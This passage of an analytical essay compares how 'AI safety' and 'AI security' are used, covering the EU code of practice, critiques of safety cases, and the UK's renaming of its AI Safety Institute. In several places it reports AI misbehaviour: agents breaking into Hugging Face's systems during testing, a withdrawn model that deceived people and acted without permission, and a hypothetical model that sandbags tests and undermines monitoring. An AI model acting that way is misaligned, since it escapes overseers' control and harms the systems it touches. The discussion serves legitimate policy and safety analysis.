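A report's coverage can also change while its name stays the same. The 2025 International AI Safety Report dealt with bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI and state in a note that they no longer address those issues, so the report covers less than some readers will expect from its title. But it covers more than its own definition of safety suggests, because it discusses effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, which can occur without misuse or malfunction.

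A narrower name makes it easier to say what a document leaves out. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* said that the work focused mainly on cyber risks to AI, not on wider safety issues or on cyber risks that AI creates for others. A document about AI safety could include a similar statement, but its author would have to remember that readers need one.

Umbrella terms also hide differences in how much attention each topic gets. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues ranked robustness against adversaries among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but found few papers on using machine learning for cybersecurity. Both count as safety in their scheme, so a reader could learn little about either from the total number of safety papers.

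Lin and colleagues object to broad usage mainly because it makes it harder to match a technical measure to the risk it is meant to reduce, but they accept that a broad word can be useful in public discussion and in high-level policy meant to cover every risk. That concession seems sensible, since a minister who asks whether a model is safe to release presumably wants to hear about thieves and terrorists as well as malfunctions. The engineers who have to act on the answer still need to know which of these they are dealing with.

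### Using both words

Another option is to name both fields together. The main example is the "Safety and Security" chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later.

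The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, begins by treating the two subjects as one. A company writes a single framework for managing "systemic risks", the Act's term for risks with a significant impact that come from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. It identifies and analyses those risks, and then decides whether they are acceptable. Only when the company has to reduce a risk does the text separate safety from security:

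| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the model's systemic risks acceptable | Keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable |
| Measures | Clean the training data, filter inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse some requests, give early access only to vetted users | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and state which attackers the protection should stop |
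| Attackers mentioned | People who jailbreak the model or retrain it to get past its safeguards | Outsiders, insiders and other expected threats |
| Exemption | None in this commitment | Models less capable than one that anybody can already download |

Roughly speaking, the measures in the safety column control what the model does for the people who use it, and those in the security column keep the model out of the wrong hands. This is closer to Qi and colleagues' division by what needs protection than to a division by intent, since resistance to jailbreaks counts as safety even though a jailbreaker acts deliberately. The two columns still overlap. A company that limits early access to vetted users is carrying out a safety measure under the code, although most security engineers would recognise it as access control.

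The separation also affects what companies have to do. A company whose model is weaker than a freely available one is exempt from the code's security commitment but not from its safety commitment, probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. That makes sense for theft but less for sabotage, since an intruder could do a lot of damage by secretly altering a weaker model that millions of people use.

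Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to describe the two sets of measures separately in their reports to the EU's AI Office. Companies must explain how their safety measures meet the code's standard and where they fall short. For security, they must name the attackers and explain how the measures would stop them. They must then compare the risks with both sets of measures in place against what the model could do at full capability, so the regulator can see the measures' combined effect.

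Other organisations can easily copy this arrangement. METR (2025), which tests advanced AI models, published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the chapter. The template has one section on safety and security mitigations, with separate headings for safety, security and how well the mitigations work.

This is probably the best of the compromises, but the separate duties help readers more than the double name does. A company could put "safety and security" on a cover and leave its readers as uncertain as before. Even the title of the EU's chapter can mislead on its own, because the chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A hospital that buys a small model built only to read X-rays would find no duties for that model's maker in the chapter.

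## The case that both words have lost their engineering meaning

Some critics say that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety and security engineering without its methods. This concerns them more than whether people use one word or two. A hospital manager who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that somebody has done the kind of work a nuclear operator does before starting a reactor. The fullest statement of this objection is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry.

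### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. They credit him with the first formal methods of risk analysis. An engineer can estimate how likely a reactor is to fail and how many people the failure would kill. How much of that risk the public should accept is a question about values, and Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ended with the estimate. He still recommended a limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be about the risk of ordinary life. His design target was at least a thousand times lower.

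A limit like this is a risk threshold, and engineers use it to work out how reliable a safety device must be. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously about once a year, and the regulator will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The shut-off valve may then fail in at most one in 5,000 emergencies, or 0.02 per cent. Engineers group such requirements into four safety integrity levels. This valve would need level 3, which covers failure rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

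Engineers then need evidence that the device is good enough. Verification means checking that it meets its safety specification, and validation means checking that it does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. A valve that closes within the specified two seconds passes verification, but it fails validation if dirty water at the plant jams it.

The evidence also has to concern a particular use. Aviation authorities certify a design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. In their view, a model's score on a set of puzzles is very weak evidence of whether it can identify targets for an army.

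AI developers also set thresholds, but these measure what a model can do, whereas a safety integrity level measures how often a protection may fail. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability.

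OpenAI also chose its own thresholds, and this kind of decision troubles Khlaaf and Myers West most. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. Following Starr, they see technologists making that decision as a sign of autocracy.

### What happened to the terms

Khlaaf and Myers West call the change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". They concentrate on three terms:

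| Term | Engineering meaning | Meaning they find in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets, even when it works as intended | Giving a model the right aims, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system meets a threshold for a specific use | A way to set targets, a safeguard in its own right, or support for a broad claim such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe |
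| Red-teaming | Staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model |

The complaint about "safety" goes back to Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits. She separates alignment, safety and security. Alignment, in her account, is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety work starts from the harm the system could cause, whether or not it meets its requirements. A delivery robot might deliver parcels as fast as possible, exactly as its owner wants, and knock people over on the pavement.

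An alignment researcher could fairly answer that a robot like this isn't aligned with human values, and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already covered such side effects. But Khlaaf argues that even a system with well-intentioned specifications needs a risk assessment, because it can cause harm nobody has explored. A developer who has trained the robot to avoid pedestrians still has to find out how often it hits them.

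Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, as Qi and colleagues later did. She adds that a safety assessment can often cover security threats, since a threat is one kind of hazard. Security methods are less suitable for assessing harm in general. Some people have proposed rewarding outsiders who report harmful model behaviour, as software companies do for reports of security flaws. They would rank the reports with security scoring systems, but those systems rate weaknesses in software, so they would be a poor guide to how badly a biased answer might hurt a job applicant.

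Red-teaming shows why the wording can matter. A bank's red team might break in to see whether anybody notices. An AI red team usually tries prompts until the model produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. This is useful work, but a customer who takes "red-teamed" in the bank's sense will wrongly believe that the AI company has practised responding to an attack.

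### Safety cases, old and new

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

A manufacturer makes a pump that gives painkillers to adults on a hospital ward. Its main claim is that the pump is acceptably safe for this purpose. One hazard is an overdose, so the manufacturer argues that the software limits the dose and that a separate valve closes if the software fails. The evidence might include test results for both parts and records of how nurses use the pump. If the hospital wants to use the pump on newborn babies, the argument no longer holds, because a safe dose for an adult could kill a baby.

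*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Some of the resulting arguments have no real counterpart in older industries, where a pump's manufacturer does not have to worry that the pump is deceiving its testers. Anthropic, for example, has considered a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring.

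Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that safety cases could help with AI but that the AI versions leave out too much. An engineer starts a safety case when development starts and maintains it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written theirs about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because the test planes didn't crash. For a model, the equivalent decisions might include removing information about biological weapons from its training data.

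They also find gaps in the arguments. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but includes no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Even if a model fails 50 hacking exercises, the developer still has to explain why an attacker with better tools and more time wouldn't succeed with it.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a related point about Google DeepMind's framework, which describes setting a target for a model's robustness on the basis of a safety case. They think this gets the order wrong, because society should first decide what risk it will accept, and the safety case should then show whether the system meets that standard. Otherwise, the developer chooses both how its model is tested and what counts as passing.

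Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision already made. Greenblatt, an AI researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is for collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They defend the method reasonably, but they also concede that calling something a safety case guarantees very little, even in the industries that invented the term.

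### The people around the machine

Critics also object that AI researchers look for the causes of accidents mainly inside the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from the 2016 paper with real failures.

One was the Uber crash of 2018, in which the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber already had a plan for inattentive drivers, which a technical reading of the crash would recommend along with better software. Managers could review how drivers behaved and warn them, but American crash investigators found that they rarely did so, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". People also failed to use an existing safety feature in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The driver could have overridden the car at any time, but he relied too much on the automation and didn't understand its limits.

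Their third case is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors could revise their practice on that evidence, but four cases would not change Watson's predictions. A version for genetic data did better because such data are consistent and plentiful. This supports the engineers' demand for evidence about a particular use, since calling Watson safe would have meant little without specifying the version and its use.

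Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety has to include users, managers and the people a system affects. Dobbe later responded to the International AI Safety Report from a system safety perspective in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also addresses organisations, recommending senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses and rewards for habitually critical staff.

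Within this camp, Khlaaf and Myers West want "safety" to have a more precise meaning, but Raji and Dobbe want a wider one that includes harms such as poorly paid data labelling and the climate effects of computing. These may be serious harms, but a safety engineer would struggle to set a failure rate for them.

### Why they think national security suffers

Khlaaf and Myers West deny that a country in an arms race has to accept less safety in return for more security. Armed forces depend on equipment that works, and they got it partly through military safety standards. When JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future but reliable power plants would help to, they replied that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

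They describe several ways weaker standards could harm a military. An officer responsible for managing risk might approve a system because its paperwork uses familiar terms. Commercial and military models may also share training data and suppliers, so an adversary who tampers with the commercial version could affect the military one. The model may also be unreliable, and when one system passes its output to another, errors accumulate before anyone fires a weapon.

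Khlaaf and Myers West's examples include a Pentagon task force on generative AI, which they say evaluated general capabilities instead of following established defence practice. They also discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where one algorithm used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. This is good evidence that an army used a poorly validated system, but weaker evidence about vocabulary, because they don't show that a changed definition of safety led anybody to approve the algorithm.

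Military use was also AI Now's main concern when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In the organisation's statement, Khlaaf (2025) noted that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. She said that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but warned against approving the models too soon after superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security". She asked for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. She objected that a security institute could end up helping to put insecure models into military systems.

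### A model without a single use

Developers reply that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify. The same chatbot may write a poem, correct a tax form and advise a nurse. If a regulator required a complete safety case for every use in advance, the developer could never finish.

Khlaaf accepts part of this. In 2023 she wrote that the scale and unpredictability of machine-learning models make it hard to determine a tolerable risk, and that many ways of checking ordinary software don't transfer to them. Programmers can inspect the rules they wrote, but the design of a learning system determines only how it learns, not what it learns. She also rejects methods that rely on hardware failure rates. A worn component fails more or less at random, while a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do.

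She proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather. A model's users would assess each intended application separately, considering who uses it, whom it affects and how somebody could attack it. A hospital could then assess a chatbot for drafting discharge letters without having to assess it for unrelated uses, such as writing poems.

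This answers the reply fairly well when somebody has chosen a use. An army that wants a model to suggest targets knows the use, so the model's versatility doesn't justify skipping the tests. The answer works less well for dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an assessment of hospital letters would not have prevented that.

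Khlaaf and Myers West of AI Now treated the worry that a model might undermine its developers' safety measures as speculative and impossible to verify. In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission, according to reporting quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The incident weakens AI Now's claim because it gives safety engineers a hazard of this kind to analyse, even if its probability is still hard to estimate.

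### How far AISI and OpenAI meet the objection

AISI has probably adopted the form of the engineering method more fully than its substance. It made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches of them. One sets out an "inability" argument, that a model can't carry out a cyberattack. Another covers AI control, which relies on measures meant to contain a model even if it tries to cause harm. These documents make developers' assumptions easier to examine. But Feakins and colleagues place this work in the tradition they criticise for concentrating on deployment, and Khlaaf and Myers West fault the institute for evaluating general capabilities.

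OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further in one respect by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This moves the argument back into development, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. It also gives the safety case a definite setting, because a training run takes place on known computers with known connections, however customers later use the model.

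The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, test the isolated environments that contain them and keep records that nobody can alter. A monitoring system would alert a staff member and automatically pause a run that looked dangerous. This is recognisable safety engineering, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

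OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. This admission answers part of the complaint about misleading terms. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the measures would be enough, but thought that fully carrying them out would greatly improve on current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The bodies it names as reviewing or overseeing these decisions are OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so this is not the independent scrutiny AI Now asked for.

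OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard, as an influence. Khlaaf had used a draft of that standard as an example of risk management, which concerns how an organisation handles risks in general. A company could follow the standard well and still not know how often a particular model fails.

The question of who sets the thresholds has changed less. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI called in September 2026 for "informed democratic choices" about whether AI should be allowed to improve itself without human involvement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the company later proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and said society should set them. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before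 crossing each limit. This division of labour resembles Starr's, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it. The limits would also be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may track capability, but it doesn't measure how many people a model is likely to hurt, and outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

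## The case for calling government work on AI "security"

While engineers were objecting that the AI industry used "safety" and "security" too loosely, the British government thought "safety" was the wrong word for what its AI institute did.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that AI makes easier, such as producing images of child sexual abuse.

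The institute would also work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies. The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help it assess the risks of the most advanced models. Other partners included the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and what the government called "the national security community". The press release said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced an agreement with the American AI company Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

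Kyle didn't need Parliament's approval for any of this because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the institute was created by ministerial decision, not legislation. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

### The government's reasons

The first reason was accuracy, since "security" is a natural word for testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, how it could help them carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control.

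He also said the institute had found that in 2024 AI models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that testers could get past the safeguards of every model they examined. To show that criminals were already using AI, he mentioned a $25 million theft in which the attackers used live deepfakes on a video call to pose as bank officials.

Kyle told ITN, in an interview reported by Brooksl, that he was changing the name because he wanted to be "honest with the public" about this work. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security "from the start".

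A critic of the renaming gives Hogarth's claim some support. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti complained that the government was "doubling down" on the institute's existing focus on a narrow set of risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using AI.

Hogarth may well have been right about the institute's main focus, but its original remit was wider than his remark suggests. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, said the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects, including the danger that AI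 would manipulate public opinion, or reinforce biases when transport or emergency services used it.

This makes it hard to accept everything Kyle said about continuity. He promised that the institute's work "won't change" and, in the same sentence, that it would have a "renewed focus". Ruling out bias left the work unchanged only if the institute had never worked on bias.

Kyle's second reason, as he told his Munich audience, was that the new name brought the institute into line with "what most people would expect". He also wrote of "public expectations" in his letter to Onwurah (Kyle, 2025). He cited no poll on either occasion.

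The third reason was economic. Kyle argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so research into its dangers helps the technology spread. The institute would find out what a model could do, the company that made it would reduce the risks, and the public could then enjoy the benefits with more confidence. He stressed that the tests were not "a barrier to market access". In the ITN interview he said companies were cooperating voluntarily to deal with dangers before releasing their models.

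This is a reasonable case for testing models but a weaker one for the new name. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a medical chatbot wants to know that it will recommend the right dose. She may be glad to hear that it won't help terrorists, but that is unlikely to decide the purchase. In his letter, Kyle left this kind of trust to his department's separate work on "AI assurance", which was meant to ensure that the economy adopted AI safely and responsibly.

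### A country's security and a computer's security

Kyle used "security" to mean national security and protection from crime. In Munich he described risks to "our people, their way of life", and the sovereignty and stability that way of life depends on. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the asset here is the country, whereas in the narrow sense of AI security it is the AI system.

| Risk | Did the government's announcements cover it? | AI security in the narrow sense? |
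|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack | Yes | No |
| A fraudster makes a deepfake of a bank official | Yes | No |
| An AI agent escapes its operators' control | Yes, in Kyle's speech and letter | No, unless the agent itself counts as an attacker |
| A foreign state steals a company's model weights | No mention | Yes |
| A hiring system discriminates against women | No, the government ruled out bias | No |

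The institute's new partners included experts on protecting AI systems, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, including for AI. But neither the speech nor the letter made protecting AI systems the institute's main job.

Researchers who use "AI security" for their own field often mean something else. *AI Security Priorities* defines it as the area where AI and cybersecurity meet, which includes protecting model weights, assessing whether models make cyberattacks more likely, and using AI for defence. It treats AI's wider role in national security strategy as mostly outside its scope, so research on biological weapons, which was near the top of Kyle's list, would not obviously belong.

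The third row of the table fits the new name least well. In his letter, Kyle warned that without people directing AI systems, risks might come not only from malicious users but also "from the models themselves". In Munich he had said that losing control of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most things people can, would be "catastrophic". The narrow definition of security excludes loss of control because nobody is attacking the system. Until then, most people would have called it a safety problem.

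*AI Security Priorities* offers one way around the difficulty by including in its definition the use of information security techniques to contain AI agents that may be malicious. If the AI is the adversary, controlling it is a security task. This description fits an agent that tries to escape, but it is strained when applied to a model that simply misunderstands its instructions.

In December 2025, after the announcement, the minister answering a parliamentary question still described building evidence on models that behave in unintended ways as part of the institute's role (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The AI Security Institute also still uses both words. In *Our Research Agenda*, it calls itself the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research".

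People who knew only the new name and the press release interpreted the change very differently. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treated it as a move towards cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* did the same, saying the institute would now concentrate on countering AI cyber threats. Both descriptions left out much of Kyle's list, such as biological weapons.

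Others disagreed about whether the institute's remit had grown or shrunk. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role", in which the institute would look at fraud and child sexual abuse as well as threats to human existence. More than a year later, OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) also called the mandate broader. Most critics thought the government had narrowed it. Both descriptions are partly right, because on the same day the government added a team on crime and excluded bias from the institute's work. No one could have inferred both changes from the name alone.

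### What critics feared the institute would neglect

One worry was that a focus on misuse would neglect accidents. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the harms the government had listed all had "a clear perpetrator", such as a hacker or a fraudster. But a model that helps run a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market could malfunction without any perpetrator. The Center compared studying only misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

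That was a fair reading of the press release, but it fits Kyle's speech and letter less well. He mentioned the use of AI in critical infrastructure when he explained why the government couldn't ignore risks from the models themselves. His main concern was AI that acts without human direction. It's not clear that he also meant an ordinary fault in a grid's control software, which could still leave a city without power.

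The Center didn't much mind the new name, and told American policymakers they could copy it provided their own institute kept working on technical faults as well as misuse. MacKenzie reported in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar view. He said the name might change but the work had to continue.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, was more worried about bias. The journalist Mark Say quoted Michael Birtwistle, one of its associate directors, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that governments have to deal with threats to national security, and he welcomed action on crime. But he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and he said it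 was unclear whether they still had a plan for it. He also said somebody needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Birtwistle cited the International AI Safety Report of 2025 to show that bias causes real harm, and Kyle cited it to show the danger from autonomous models. The report covered both subjects, so each could use it to defend his own priorities.

Birtwistle also answered Kyle's economic argument. He reminded The Independent of scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that public opinion could turn against AI if the government did nothing about such risks. If he was right, a government that wanted people to adopt AI had a practical reason to keep studying bias.

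Kyle wrote in his letter that his department would instead deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. This answers part of Birtwistle's question. But supporting remedies is different from testing the newest models for bias, and the institute's access to the companies would have made it well suited to that testing. Computer Weekly has since reported that Andy Burnham's government had disbanded Kyle's department and was setting up a new one that combined science with business and trade. The new department would now have to keep Kyle's promise.

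The change may also have made it harder for outsiders to influence the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left the people AI affects with fewer ways to challenge decisions. For example, a charity that helps people wrongly accused of benefit fraud by an algorithm has little to discuss with an institute that doesn't work on bias. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to powerful internet platforms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised concerns about military use.

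Some people in the security field are uneasy about the language of national security too. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), a forum post by the founder of an Australian AI security company, argues that this language changes what people try to protect. Its main example is that trying to stop China from stealing American companies' models can distract from weaknesses in the AI systems that ordinary organisations use. It also recalls the 1990s, when governments treated strong encryption as a threat to national security and asked for secret ways round it, which criminals could also have used.

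One of Kyle's decisions shows why the post's point matters, though the post isn't about the British institute. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those that anyone can download. He then said the government would share the results with allies but couldn't discuss them publicly. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would also help anyone who wants to build one. But it also means that outside researchers and companies considering the model can't check the tests.

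### A message to Washington?

Many commentators thought the government was really trying to please the Trump administration. JD Vance had made his remark about "hand-wringing" at the Paris summit days earlier. Britain and the United States had then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which 60 countries endorsed. Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025), published the day before Kyle's speech, linked the new name to Washington's move away from safety. It also quoted Kyle calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress".

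Meyer wrote in *Fortune* that the change "appears to be part of" a strategy of falling into lockstep with Trump. A week after the announcement, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) discussed it alongside the Trump administration's plans to dismiss staff at the American AI Safety Institute. By November, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) was stating without hedging that Britain had shifted its policy away from AI safety and aligned it with the new American priorities.

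None of the government's documents gives pleasing the United States as a reason for the name. In Munich, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, but he didn't mention the American government. He told ITN that Britain had declined to sign the main Paris agreement because it didn't deal with the national security issues that worried him. The lack of any official statement proves little, since a minister who had chosen a name to please an ally would be unlikely to say so in a press release.

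The timing is also weak evidence about whether American politics influenced the change. Vance's speech probably came too late to cause it, because officials would have needed more than a few days to plan a new team and arrange partnerships with other parts of government. But Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI a few weeks earlier, so British ministers already had a fair idea of what Washington wanted.

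The best evidence of a political motive is probably the sentence about bias and freedom of speech. The government could have given the institute more work on weapons and crime without mentioning bias or free speech. Kyle chose to say that its scientists were "not politicians" and didn't decide what counted as discrimination, which would have reassured people who suspected AI safety of being a cover for censorship. Some were in Washington and others in Britain, and the documents don't show which group he had in mind.

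*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) is more cautious. It lists the British and American renamings with the changing themes of the international AI summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It argues that each change had its own cause, but that all of them moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before companies release their models. This argument fits the names of the summits better than it fits Kyle's speech, in which he warned of catastrophe and promised more testing.

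British critics have also suspected a domestic motive. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, said that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting its language from safety to growth, according to the debate as republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked whether safety rules would be off limits to the planned "AI growth lab", which would have powers to modify regulations. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the lab would have "robust safeguards" for safety and fundamental rights. The government does acknowledge growth as a motive, since the title of its press release includes the word.

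### How people hear the two words

Nobody seems to have published a poll or experiment testing Kyle's claim about public expectations, so there is no direct evidence for it, or for Birtwistle's opposite claim that the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Kyle's claim would be easy to test. A polling company could ask half of a sample what an AI Safety Institute should work on and the other half what an AI Security Institute should work on, offering both the same list of issues, from biological weapons to biased hiring. It could also ask which institute people would trust more.

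Pollsters have often put the two words in the same question. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that slowed AI down. About 80 per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports a poll that offered 1,007 likely American voters a choice between banning more powerful AI systems and making companies adopt "safety and security measures". They preferred the measures by 66 per cent to 21. The two words are popular together, but these polls can't show which one accounts for the support.

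Other surveys have weighed safety against other goals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between policies that differed in several ways at once, and on average preferred safety to innovation. In Britain, *UK Compass* describes a survey of 2,774 adults who chose safety over economic opportunity on six policy questions, including copyright, child safety and access to health service data. This gives Birtwistle some support, because the protection people wanted went well beyond weapons and crime. But they might have given the same answers if the pollsters had used the word "security" instead.

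The closest thing to a test of wording is a 2019 American survey experiment on other terms. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that when people were asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management, the choice of term made no difference to their answers. This is a reason not to assume that a new name changes minds. The choice between "safety" and "security" might still matter, since the two words differ in political associations as well as in meaning.

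Those associations matter to some AI safety advocates. *Alignment and safety part one*, a blog post by one of the British institute's founding research directors, argues that people have confused AI safety with "wokeness", and that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the confusion to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. This was easier because early work on making language models safe had concentrated heavily on racial and gender bias. The post says the attack led to "some rebranding as AI security", but that it is unclear how well the attack worked.

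Before the renaming, advocates had other reasons to consider the word "security". In online discussions, some pointed out that social media companies already used "safety" for removing pornography and racist abuse. They thought "security" carried more prestige, and that the methods of security researchers, who expect an intelligent opponent, suited the problem of a superintelligent AI. Others replied that the word makes people think of outsiders breaking in, but they feared the AI itself.

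Officials may not dislike "safety" as much as this suggests. In the comments on *3 reasons why I prefer “AGI safety” to “AI alignment”*, one participant suggested that leaders who react badly to the word are thinking of people who want to ban guns, and would not object to teaching people to handle guns safely. Another mentioned that DARPA, the military research agency, had run programmes called Safe Genes, Safe Documents and Safe Autonomy.

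## Which field answers for jailbreaks, misuse and AI agents that attack

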